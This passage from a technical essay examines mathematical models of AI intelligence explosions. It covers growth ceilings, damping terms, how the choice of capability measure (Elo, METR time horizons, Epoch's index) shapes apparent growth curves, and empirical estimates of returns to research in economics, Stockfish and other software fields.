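Percentage gains work in a similar way. Successive gains of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on raise the level by at most about 21 per cent in total. Gains of 100, 50, 33, 25 per cent and so on multiply the level by 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, so after n generations it is n + 1 times its starting value. The level grows linearly without limit, even though the percentages shrink towards zero. Anyone who predicts a ceiling because gains are shrinking therefore has to show how fast they shrink.

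### Damping terms

The logistic equation creates a ceiling by subtracting a second term from exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

If K is one million, the second term cancels 0.1 per cent of the growth at a level of 1,000, half of it at 500,000 and all of it at one million.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord applies the same idea to faster growth, with dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K. If f(A) = A² and K is 10¹², growth stops at a level of one million. If the level starts at 1 and time is in years, it would become infinite after exactly one year without the second term. The second term barely changes the curve up to 1,000, which the level reaches about nine hours before the year ends. The level reaches 99 per cent of its ceiling about 50 seconds after the year ends. The example shows that a bounded process can still have a nearly vertical rise, but the equation ignores the time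 that development takes, so it is no guide to real AI.

More generally, growth stops wherever a damping term g(A), negligible at first, becomes as large as f(A). Ord suggests that the system may be running out of room for improvement, or that its own size and complexity may be slowing it down. In the second case, it could stall far below the best achievable level.

Jones's equation has no such term. Each doubling of A makes the next 1 per cent increase in A harder to find by the same factor, whether A is 10 or 10 billion. Ord calls the equation's lack of a ceiling a by-product of this simple power law. This lack is therefore not evidence that AI has no ceiling.

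### Burtsev's finite frontier

Burtsev builds the ceiling into the difficulty of research. On his logarithmic scale of capability, x = 0 is today's level and x = 1 is the limit of the current research paradigm. Without help from AI, progress follows

dx/dt = r(1 − x)²,

where r sets the pace. The same effort achieves a quarter as much at x = 0.5 as at the start, and a hundredth as much at x = 0.9. The level approaches 1 but never reaches it.

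Near the frontier, the rate at which research gets harder rises without limit. His reproduction number R compares AI's feedback with that rate, so R falls to zero if the feedback's strength is bounded. Any self-amplifying phase, in which R is above 1, therefore ends.

His scenarios differ only in the strength of the feedback. He sets r so that, without feedback, capability reaches 0.5 after 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys on human-level AI. He calls a capability of 0.5 artificial general intelligence and 0.8 superintelligence. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

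| Feedback strength | Peak R | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

All five rows have the same ceiling, but the time between the two thresholds ranges from 72 years to less than six months. With a strength of 3, R is above 1 only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, so the self-amplifying phase ends well before the first threshold. The second threshold still arrives 71 years earlier. Even with a strength of 0.5, when R never comes close to 1, it arrives 22 years earlier.

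Burtsev presents the scenarios as illustrations, with assumed parameters and arbitrary positions for the two thresholds. The frontier also applies to only one paradigm. A new architecture or training method could move it outwards and start another self-amplifying phase, so the model doesn't imply a final ceiling.

### Limits on the level and limits on speed

Limiting how fast capability can rise has a different effect from limiting capability itself. Every process in the table starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A² until it reaches its limit.

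| Limit | t = 0.9 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | infinite | no value | no value |
| Level at most 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Speed at most 100 per unit of time | 10 | 20 | 120 | 1,920 |
| Growth rate at most 1,000 per cent, compounded continuously | 10 | 27 | about 600,000 | about 10⁸⁴ |

Only a limit on the level makes growth bounded, and it gives a plateau. A limit on absolute speed gives a straight line, and a limit on the percentage growth rate gives an exponential. The three limited processes and the unlimited one are identical until t = 0.9. At t = 1 the process with a limited level is the highest of the three limited ones, but by t = 20 it is the lowest.

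Ord thinks that AI could reach a limit on its growth rate before it reaches a limit on its capability. The first three of his four phases follow from a minimum cycle time: exponential growth at a human pace, super-exponential growth while automation shortens the cycle, and then much faster exponential growth. In the fourth phase, capability nears its ceiling and levels off, as in the logistic equation.

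Suppose, for example, that each cycle doubles capability. The first cycle takes a year, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The cycle time reaches its minimum after about nine years, when capability is 17 million times its starting value. If the ceiling is a trillion times the starting value, capability comes close to it about a year and a half later. Without the minimum or the ceiling, capability would become infinite after 10 years, so a model with that singularity would describe the first nine years exactly and then fail.

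### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

A logistic process at 1 per cent of its ceiling grows 1 per cent more slowly than the matching exponential. At a level of 1,000, a ceiling of one million lowers the growth rate by 0.1 per cent and a ceiling of one billion lowers it by 0.0001 per cent. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish these two ceilings. If a forecaster can measure growth rates to within 10 per cent, the slowdown can be detected only once the level reaches a tenth of the ceiling, when the ceiling is a little more than three doublings away.

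In some models growth slows even later, which leaves less warning of the ceiling. If the damping factor is 1 − (A/K)⁴ instead of the logistic 1 − A/K, growth at half the ceiling is only 6 per cent below the exponential rate.

Even after growth reaches its inflexion point, where absolute growth stops speeding up, a forecaster has to assume a formula to estimate the ceiling. If the inflexion comes at a level of 100, the ceiling is 200 under the logistic equation but about 150 under the formula with the fourth power. Growth may also slow for reasons unrelated to a ceiling, such as a fall in investment. Forecasters therefore have to estimate a ceiling mostly from knowledge of what could cause one.

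### Limits of intelligence itself

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and considers possible bounds on intelligence. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined a measure called universal intelligence. It scores an agent by the reward it can expect in every environment that a computer program could generate:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ))·V(μ).

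V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it because it would have to consider every possible program.

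On this measure, intelligence has a ceiling by definition, but that does not establish how close people or present AI systems are to it, or how much an agent halfway there could accomplish. Ord reaches a similar conclusion without a formula, arguing that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game that favored its opponent, and could not predict some chaotic systems.

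*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) makes the much stronger claim that, under certain assumptions, no machine can design one more intelligent than itself. The argument is that a designer would know its creation's code and know that the creation's mathematical beliefs are true, so the designer could work out whatever its creation knows. The paper allows that the result might not apply to several machines working together.

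The assumption about the designer's knowledge fits modern AI poorly. Developers train a system and then test it, without proving that its beliefs are true. Chess programs also play far better than the people who designed them. The theorem may still apply to a machine that requires such a proof before it builds a successor.

### Limits of a paradigm and its data

Ord suggests that the best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best system that could run on the same computer, and that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. He doesn't estimate either gap. Growth could also stop earlier if the first self-improving AI has a weakness it can't repair.

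Training data is another possible limit, because much useful knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses statistical results under which avoidable error cannot fall faster than N^(−r), where N is the number of examples and r depends on the problem. For r = 0.5, halving the avoidable error takes at least four times as many examples. Returns diminish but have no ceiling, since the error can still approach zero if N keeps growing.

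Whether N can keep growing depends partly on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Jafari and colleagues define effective data as the real data plus ρ times the synthetic data, where ρ is the value of a synthetic example relative to a real one. If ρ stays above some positive minimum, developers can generate as much effective data as they can pay for. If ρ falls quickly enough as synthetic data accumulates, effective data has a ceiling. The paper proposes a way to estimate ρ but doesn't estimate it.

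### Energy and space

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A one-gigawatt data centre at that temperature could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Ordinary computing cannot avoid this minimum, but the minimum is lower for colder hardware, and reversible computing could in principle avoid most of it.

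The energy supply is finite too. The Sun's output is about 4 × 10¹⁷ gigawatts, or about 58 doublings from one gigawatt. An AI industry that began with one gigawatt and doubled its power use every year would need the Sun's entire output in less than 60 years. Exponential growth in energy use would therefore have to end fairly soon on a historical scale, but only after an enormous increase.

Beyond the Solar System, the available resources grow at best as the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. After t years of expansion, the annual growth rate is at most 3/t, or 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a millennium. Ord notes that the galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so an intelligence that used all of them might surpass one confined to a single star, but it would take a very long time to develop.

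The time it takes to build power plants and data centres could hold AI back long before any of this. As an illustration, Burtsev assumes that his second threshold takes 100 times as much computation as the first, and that available computation grows by 25 per cent a year, compounded continuously. If the industry has only twice the computation it needs at the first threshold, the time between the thresholds in the scenario with a feedback strength of 3 rises from 11.8 years to about 15.6, so infrastructure delays capability in this example but does not cap it.

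### Can facility data rule out a singularity?

Jafari and colleagues try to turn limits on resources into conditions that operators and regulators can check. They write capability as I and assume that

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)·φ(t).

Here φ is the rate at which a facility can process information for training. It is the smallest of three limits, set by power and cooling, memory bandwidth, and connection bandwidth. Each limit includes a conversion factor for the capability gained per bit. Φ represents the effect of present capability on further improvement. If φ stays finite and Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I, capability cannot become infinite in finite time.

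The theorem is correct, but it doesn't provide a ceiling. If Φ(I) = I and φ is constant, capability can grow exponentially forever. A power cap doesn't rule out a singularity by itself either. If Φ(I) = I², the bound still allows capability to become infinite at a finite date, even if φ is constant. The outcome depends on whether Φ meets the familiar condition on the returns exponent.

The paper's more detailed model of investment includes rising prices for chips and power, and limits on borrowing, which together keep capital growth at or below an exponential rate. In a simpler case study, capital becomes infinite at a finite date, and the paper wrongly says that capability still stays finite if feedback is only proportional. For example, if dI/dt = I/(10 − t) and I starts at 1, then I = 10/(10 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 10. The paper's theorem requires a bounded growth rate, and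 infinite capital violates that requirement.

Jafari and colleagues call their conditions testable, but several obstacles stand in the way:

- They never estimate the capability gained per bit. Without that number, measurements of power and bandwidth put no limit on capability.
- They measure capability by how far a system's errors have fallen towards an irreducible minimum. If average error is now twice that minimum, capability can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69 units. A measure with a maximum can't become infinite, so the definition has already ruled out the singularity that the tests are meant to detect.
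- They treat scales that differ by an added constant as equivalent, but the constant changes the estimated exponent. For an exponential process at a level of 1, adding 9 to the scale changes the exponent there from 1 to 10.
- Their formula for sample size implies that distinguishing an exponent of 1.1 from 1 could take about 620 observations, if the scatter in log speed is as large as the spread in log capability. Developers release leading models far too rarely for that.

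One of their tests also counts failing to find an exponent above 1 toward certifying a system as safe, so noisy data would make a system more likely to pass. Another version requires the upper confidence limit to be below 1, which is much safer. They apply neither version to real data. Records of power, bandwidth and development speed would still be useful, but the framework cannot yet use them to certify that a singularity is impossible.

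### An estimate of the distance to the limit

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much progress could happen before software reaches its limit. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research and that the amount of computation stays fixed. Their simulation has three main uncertain inputs:

- how much research speeds up at the moment of automation
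- the returns to software research, expressed as a ratio r like the earlier λ/β, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6
- the distance to the limit of software efficiency, with a range from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten

They use a Monte Carlo method, which simulates progress many times with randomly drawn inputs. In the simulation, returns worsen as software nears its limit. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that at least ten years of progress would.

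The assumed limit matters much more for the second result than for the first. A year of recent progress is roughly one order of magnitude, so three years of progress fit well below even the nearest limit in the range. Ten years of progress would exceed a limit only six or eight orders of magnitude away, however high r is. When returns are strong enough to bring software close to its limit within a year, the distance to the limit largely determines the size of the explosion.

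That distance is also the most speculative input. To estimate the part beyond the efficiency of the human brain, Davidson asked various people to suggest how software might improve further and guess how large the gains would be, then had others review the results. In a reply to comments on the paper, he accepted the criticism that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range and that very dramatic explosions deserve more probability. The 20 per cent figure is best read as a consequence of these guesses.

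### How much room a ceiling leaves

Even the low end of that range, six orders of magnitude, is a millionfold gain in efficiency. If the compute needed to run AI fell as much as the compute needed to train it, the same chips could run a million times as many copies. If only a tenfold gain remained, software alone could not produce an explosion of that size, whatever the value of r, so the height of a ceiling is much more informative than its existence.

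Hardware could also keep improving after software reached a ceiling. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback through better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. Growth could slow sharply when software reached its limit, then continue at the pace of chip design and factory construction.

Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in omniscience or perfect rationality. A system could level off well below that and still be far more capable than people. If the ceiling came from physics, every developer would eventually face the same one, but if it came from a particular architecture or set of training data, two developers' systems could level off at very different levels of capability, and the developer that started later might finish higher.

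## How the choice of capability measure changes the curve

Whether a growth curve levels off or explodes can depend on the scale used to measure capability as well as on the system itself. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Toby Ord gives two reasons for this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. First, people disagree about what intelligence is. Benchmarks measure the fraction of tasks a system can do, while the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new abilities. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the ranking would not determine how much more intelligent one is than another. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 put three systems in the same order as scores of 10, 100 and 1,000.

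### One trend on three scales

Ord's example is chess. Elo ratings rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength and sets the odds that one beats another equal to the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 100 points a year. Ignoring draws, its progress looks like this:

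| Year | Lead in Elo points | Strength relative to the opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Chess programs' ratings grow linearly, their strength grows exponentially, and the share of games they win levels off. Ord complains that papers contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere, although the contrast may come only from the rating system.

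The same goes for Yudkowsky's observation that a chess program's Elo rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. If each doubling of computation adds 60 points, the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent rise roughly as the square root of computation. Returns still diminish when strength is measured by those odds, but in Roth's terms the function is √x instead of log x, which makes a large difference to the resulting growth.

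### What survives a change of scale

Suppose one modeller measures progress with A and another with B = A^m, where m is positive. If dA/dt = k·A^p, then

dB/dt = m·A^(m−1)·dA/dt = mk·A^(m−1+p).

Replacing A with B^(1/m) shows that B follows a power law too, with the exponent

1 − (1−p)/m.

If p = 0.5 and m = 2, the new exponent is 0.75, so A grows like t² and B like t⁴. The degree of the polynomial changes, but the exponent stays on the same side of 1, because dividing 1−p by a positive number can't change its sign. An exponent of 1 stays at 1. Roth's model, discussed earlier, is an example of this rule. Intelligence in that model is accumulated research raised to the power a, so setting p and m to a gives the exponent for intelligence, 2 − 1/a.

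The exponent's distance from 1 therefore means little without the growth rate on the same scale. A hyperbolic process with p = 2 has an exponent of 1.1 if m is 10 and of 11 if m is 0.1. It reaches infinity on the same date in both cases, because the change of scale divides p−1 by m but multiplies the initial growth rate by m.

A logarithm can move growth across the line at 1. If B = ln A, then

dB/dt = k·e^((p−1)B).

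For p = 1 the right side is the constant k, so when A grows exponentially, B grows linearly. If A instead grows like t², its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but the percentage growth rate of e^A, which grows like e^(t²), keeps rising. Whether a process shows self-sustaining acceleration can therefore depend on the scale used to measure capability.

A singularity is harder to remove by changing the measure. For p above 1, ln A reaches infinity on the same date as A, though it grows far more slowly. At t = 9.999, the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) equals 10,000, but its logarithm is only 9.2. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, so does the other. Switching between similar measures never changes whether or when a singularity occurs. This also holds in his step-by-step model, because rescaling capability doesn't change how long each generation takes.

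The choice of scale can still affect how easily a forecaster recognises a singularity. At a level of one million, the local exponent is 1.14 for the singular f(A) = A·(log A)² and 1.07 for A·log A, which is not singular. Noisy data could hardly separate them. If B = log A, the same two processes follow dB/dt = B² and dB/dt = B, with exponents of 2 and 1. (The forecaster would still have to assume that the pattern continues.)

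### Singularities that belong to the measure

Two measures are not similar if one can rise to infinity while the other stays finite. Ord's example is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake.

Suppose an AI makes 0.1 mistakes per hour of work, and its developers reduce this rate by 0.01 each year. After t years, its mean time between failures is 100/(10 − t) hours. It is 10 hours at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. This is a hyperbola with p = 2, the standard picture of an intelligence explosion, but the example involves no feedback. The developers make the same improvement every year, and the mean time between failures becomes infinite in year 10 only because the AI stops making mistakes on these tasks.

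Ord borrows the term "coordinate singularity" from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, which Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916, contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is called essential because it remains in any coordinates. An infinity in a capability measure could be of either kind, and one that comes only from the choice of measure could really happen.

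### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this type is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks at which an AI succeeds half the time. The time the AI takes does not affect the measure.

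Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure as METR applied it to a later set of 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering. Engineers attempted each task, typically about four times, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and a program scored the results. METR fitted a curve for each AI,

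ln(P/(1−P)) = a − b·log₂ T,

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time T, a is the AI's ability, and b is how quickly its success falls with length. At P = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

This is close to the chess model, with tasks as the opponents. If b is the same for every AI, ability a corresponds to the Elo rating and the horizon to a power of playing strength, so a steady rise in a appears as exponential growth in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit does not use release dates, so the exponential trend in METR's chart is a finding, not an assumption. But the exponential shape depends on measuring the horizon, and a chart of a would show the same progress as a straight line.

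*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a simpler model, in which an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. An AI with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80 per cent of tasks that take about 19 minutes. In this model the 50 per cent horizon is 0.69 times the mean time between failures, so it becomes infinite when the failure rate reaches zero.

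Under METR's original curve, an AI's 50 per cent horizon could become infinite even without perfect reliability. If the AI completed 60 per cent of tasks at every length, the slope b would be zero and no task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to 50 per cent. It would have no 80 per cent horizon, because its success rate would be below 80 per cent at every length.

Ord thinks that a system with an infinite horizon might still lack skills that the tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning continually from experience. Other systems might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with less computation. His theorem requires generation times to shorten for a singularity to occur, and he doubts that a rising horizon would shorten them much, because the horizon measures duration and not speed.

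The horizon is also a problematic measure at ordinary levels, because METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible one, using data on 26 AI systems, and this predicted held-out results better. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

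Suppose each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds a quarter of a unit. If an AI developer's systems gain one unit of ability a year, their time horizon will double every year up to 2 minutes, rise from 2 to 30 minutes in about a year, and then double every year again. A forecaster could easily mistake the jump for the start of an explosion and the slower growth afterwards for a ceiling, although ability rose at a constant rate throughout.

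### Percentage scores and Epoch's index

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which cannot exceed 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C−D))),

where C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s controls how quickly scores respond to capability. When C equals D, the score is 50 per cent. When the tasks on a benchmark vary widely in difficulty, s is low and the score rises more gradually.

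If capability rises linearly, with s(C−D) increasing by 2 a year, the scores in successive years are 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent. The score rises more than sixfold in the first year but gains only 10 points in the last. The apparent explosion and the apparent ceiling both come from the S-shaped curve that converts capability into scores, not from changes in how fast capability grows. Ho and colleagues chose this S-shape partly for simplicity, but scores must flatten at both ends on any test where weak systems score near zero and strong ones near 100. A true singularity in C would appear on such a test only as a fast climb to 100 per cent.

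Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting many benchmarks at once, so that harder ones still provide information where easier ones no longer do. Their original fit covered 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has no maximum, like Elo.

The index also has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the whole scale and adjusting s to match. Epoch therefore fixes two points by convention, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, an increase of 15 per cent. In the original paper's units, versions of the same two models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, an increase of 46 per cent. Both percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of zero, so neither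 is meaningful, and the same is true of a returns exponent for the index itself.

The exponent p does have some meaning for e^ECI, the measure that Cunningham and colleagues use. Adding a constant to the index multiplies e^ECI by a constant, which doesn't change p. Multiplying the index by a positive constant raises e^ECI to a power, which changes p but keeps it on the same side of 1. So whether p is above 1 has a definite answer, and p is above 1 exactly when the index would rise ever more steeply with outside inputs held fixed. But taking the exponential is still a choice. Epoch says that 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which gives no reason to think that each point multiplies some deeper quantity.

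The time horizon is one such quantity. Ho and colleagues found that it rises roughly as e^(3.69C), so capability could grow linearly in their data while the horizon grew exponentially. If that relationship held exactly, the horizon would be a power of e^ECI, and whenever one grew faster or slower than exponentially, the other would too. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests that the relationship holds only approximately.

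### The main measures compared

| Measure | Unit | Is it bounded? | Does a returns exponent mean anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | prediction error per token, in bits or nats | yes, by the unpredictability of the text | only after a conversion that needs an estimated minimum |
| Algorithmic efficiency | ratio of computation needed before and now | yes, by the best possible algorithm | yes, for a fixed target and scale of training |
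| Effective compute | operations, at a reference year's efficiency | yes, by algorithms and physical resources | yes, but growth also includes purchased hardware |
| Epoch's index | points, with arbitrary zero and size | no | not directly; for e^ECI, only whether it is above 1 |
| Time horizon | minutes or hours of human work | no | partly, since equal multiples are not equal steps |

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Loss falls as models improve, so for a growth model it has to be converted into a measure that rises, such as the inverse of the gap between the loss and its lowest achievable value. The result then depends on that minimum. If loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the inverse rises by half when the minimum is 1.7 and doubles when it is 1.8.

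Algorithmic efficiency looks like a much better measure because it is a ratio with a natural zero, but its value still depends on what developers are trying to achieve and at what scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms have saved more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so a single number for efficiency can be misleading. In their extreme example, capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises.

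Effective compute has the same problem, because it multiplies efficiency by physical computation, which is valid only if the two are interchangeable. It can also accelerate simply because companies buy more chips, so an exponent estimated from its growth may not describe self-improvement.

### Why an efficiency explosion is not an intelligence explosion

Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more copies of an AI system, but each copy is no more capable than the original. Ord therefore objects that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than intelligence. He still accepts them as a lower bound because developers can also direct research towards making systems more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that brought greater gains.

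We could express intelligence in the same units as efficiency by asking how many copies of a weaker system would do the work of one copy of a stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues do something like this by writing effective AI labour as C^γ·K, where C is capability, K is the computation that runs the AI researchers, and γ is how much capability counts relative to numbers. If each point on Epoch's index were equivalent to having 20 per cent more copies, ten points would be equivalent to having about six times as many. But the exchange rate would surely differ between tasks. More copies can run more experiments, but no number of copies can complete a proof that needs an idea none of them can have.

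Burtsev reaches the same limit with a different measure. He defines capability as the average fall in the logarithm of the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. This gives clear units, since a gain of 0.69 means costs have halved. But the measure can't include a task that was impossible at the start, because its starting cost would be infinite. He calls the measure "a local coordinate for research capability" and does not offer it as a general scale of intelligence.

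### Narrow and broad capabilities

A system that gets better at AI research need not get better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency could therefore accelerate while broad capabilities did not, if each successive gain in efficiency improved broad capabilities less.

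They express this with a "superelasticity", the percentage change in an elasticity when efficiency rises by one per cent. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

total elasticity + superelasticity > 1.

Suppose the total elasticity of the research loop is 1.05, so that efficiency accelerates. If the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities weakens by 0.1 per cent for every one per cent gain in efficiency, the sum is 1.05 − 0.1 = 0.95, and the percentage growth rate of broad capabilities falls.

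This weakening could happen because AI systems get clear feedback on easily checked work but not on much other work. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems with automatic checks. He suggests that with current methods, even unlimited effective compute might leave a system below human level where no such check exists. Cunningham and colleagues also think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect these narrow capabilities to include much of mathematics and programming, so the acceleration could still have large effects.

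The separation may not last, because a narrow system could discover a method that makes learning in general far more efficient. Single-number measures are badly suited to detecting either outcome. If AI research skills improved faster than other skills, an overall index would average the two. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on a benchmark involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

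### Why the feedback loop needs no unit of intelligence

The lack of a unit matters less for the feedback loop itself. Suppose that one per cent more efficiency raises capability C by 2 per cent, and one per cent more capability speeds up improvement by 0.3 per cent. The strength of the loop is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If another modeller measures capability as C² instead, the first elasticity doubles to 4 and the second halves to 0.15, so their product is still 0.6.

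This works for any smooth scale that puts systems in the same order, including a logarithm, because the effects of changing the scale on the two elasticities cancel out. A modeller can therefore use Epoch's index for the middle of the loop, as Cunningham and colleagues do in their calibration, without claiming that it measures intelligence in the right units. However, both elasticities must use the same scale, and the index must capture the abilities that matter for research. Rescaling can't correct the result if the index rises because systems get better at describing photographs, for example.

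The reply also covers only whether efficiency accelerates, since the loop begins and ends with efficiency, which has a natural unit. Whether capability accelerates still depends on the scale. If total elasticity is again 1.05 and capability is ln A, the percentage growth rate of capability is falling when A is about 22,000, where the logarithm alone gives a superelasticity of −0.1. That rate starts to rise only once A passes about 485 million. Efficiency accelerates from the beginning, but both measures reach infinity at the same time.

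## Estimating the strength of the feedback in AI research

The strength of the feedback loop does not depend on the unit of capability, so researchers can try to estimate it from data. Most of their work so far concerns one part of the loop, the return to research, r = λ/β. Once AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computation, r has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

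As in the example of the slow-depletion and fast-depletion fields, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives r, but only while growth is steady. If effort grows at a rate n and efficiency at a rate g, Jones's equation implies that g itself changes at a proportional rate of λn − βg. Rearranging this gives

g/n = λ/β − (proportional change in g per year)/(βn).

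The last term is zero when g is constant. The ratio overstates the return when progress is slowing down and understates it when progress is speeding up. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and effort and efficiency both triple every year, so the ratio is correctly 1. If effort then starts to grow tenfold a year, the ratio drops at once to ln 3/ln 10, or 0.48, even though the true return is still 1, because efficiency is at first still growing at its old rate. The method is least accurate in the early stages of an acceleration, when people would most want to use it.

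### The record outside AI

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that research effort had to keep rising to sustain a steady rate of progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For the United States economy as a whole, they assumed λ = 1 and estimated β at about 3.1, which gives a return of 0.32. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, and the simple ratio of the two growth rates is similar, at 0.27.

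They measured effort as investment in intellectual property divided by the earnings of college-educated men, and they could study only industries where they could match research spending to a result. They dropped the price of light, for example, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to lower it.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the same American data with a version of Jones's equation that allows for random shocks. Its best estimate of the return, 0.245, is close to the original. But research effort and productivity rise so nearly in step (correlation 0.974) that the 67 annual figures contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent ones would. The paper could not even reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity (λ = 0, p = 0.13).

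The data hardly support the belief that research affects productivity. Few people doubt that it does, but anyone who relies on the figure of 0.32 must have other reasons to believe it.

### Estimates for software

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in Elo rating into gains in efficiency, using the known effect of extra computation on the rating. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's distributed testing platform. From 255 observations between 2013 and 2024, they estimated a return of 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15.

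Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. Dividing these rates gives 2.4, almost three times the 0.81 obtained by dividing the fitted values of λ and β (0.39 and 0.48). The fitted values imply that testing growth of 23 per cent could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year. Stockfish was therefore improving much faster than it could sustain, partly because a switch to neural networks in 2020 brought a sudden jump.

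The estimate of 0.82 is too imprecise to rule out a return of 1. Developers may also have run more tests when improvements seemed likely, which would distort the estimate. Because tests consist mostly of computation, the estimate may reflect the value of experiments more than that of researchers.

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for total progress, along with the number of authors publishing in the field. They started with a broad prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that single observation.

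| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Median r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which test logical formulas | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1. The doubling time for SAT solvers is also the least direct of the four. It was derived by combining a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

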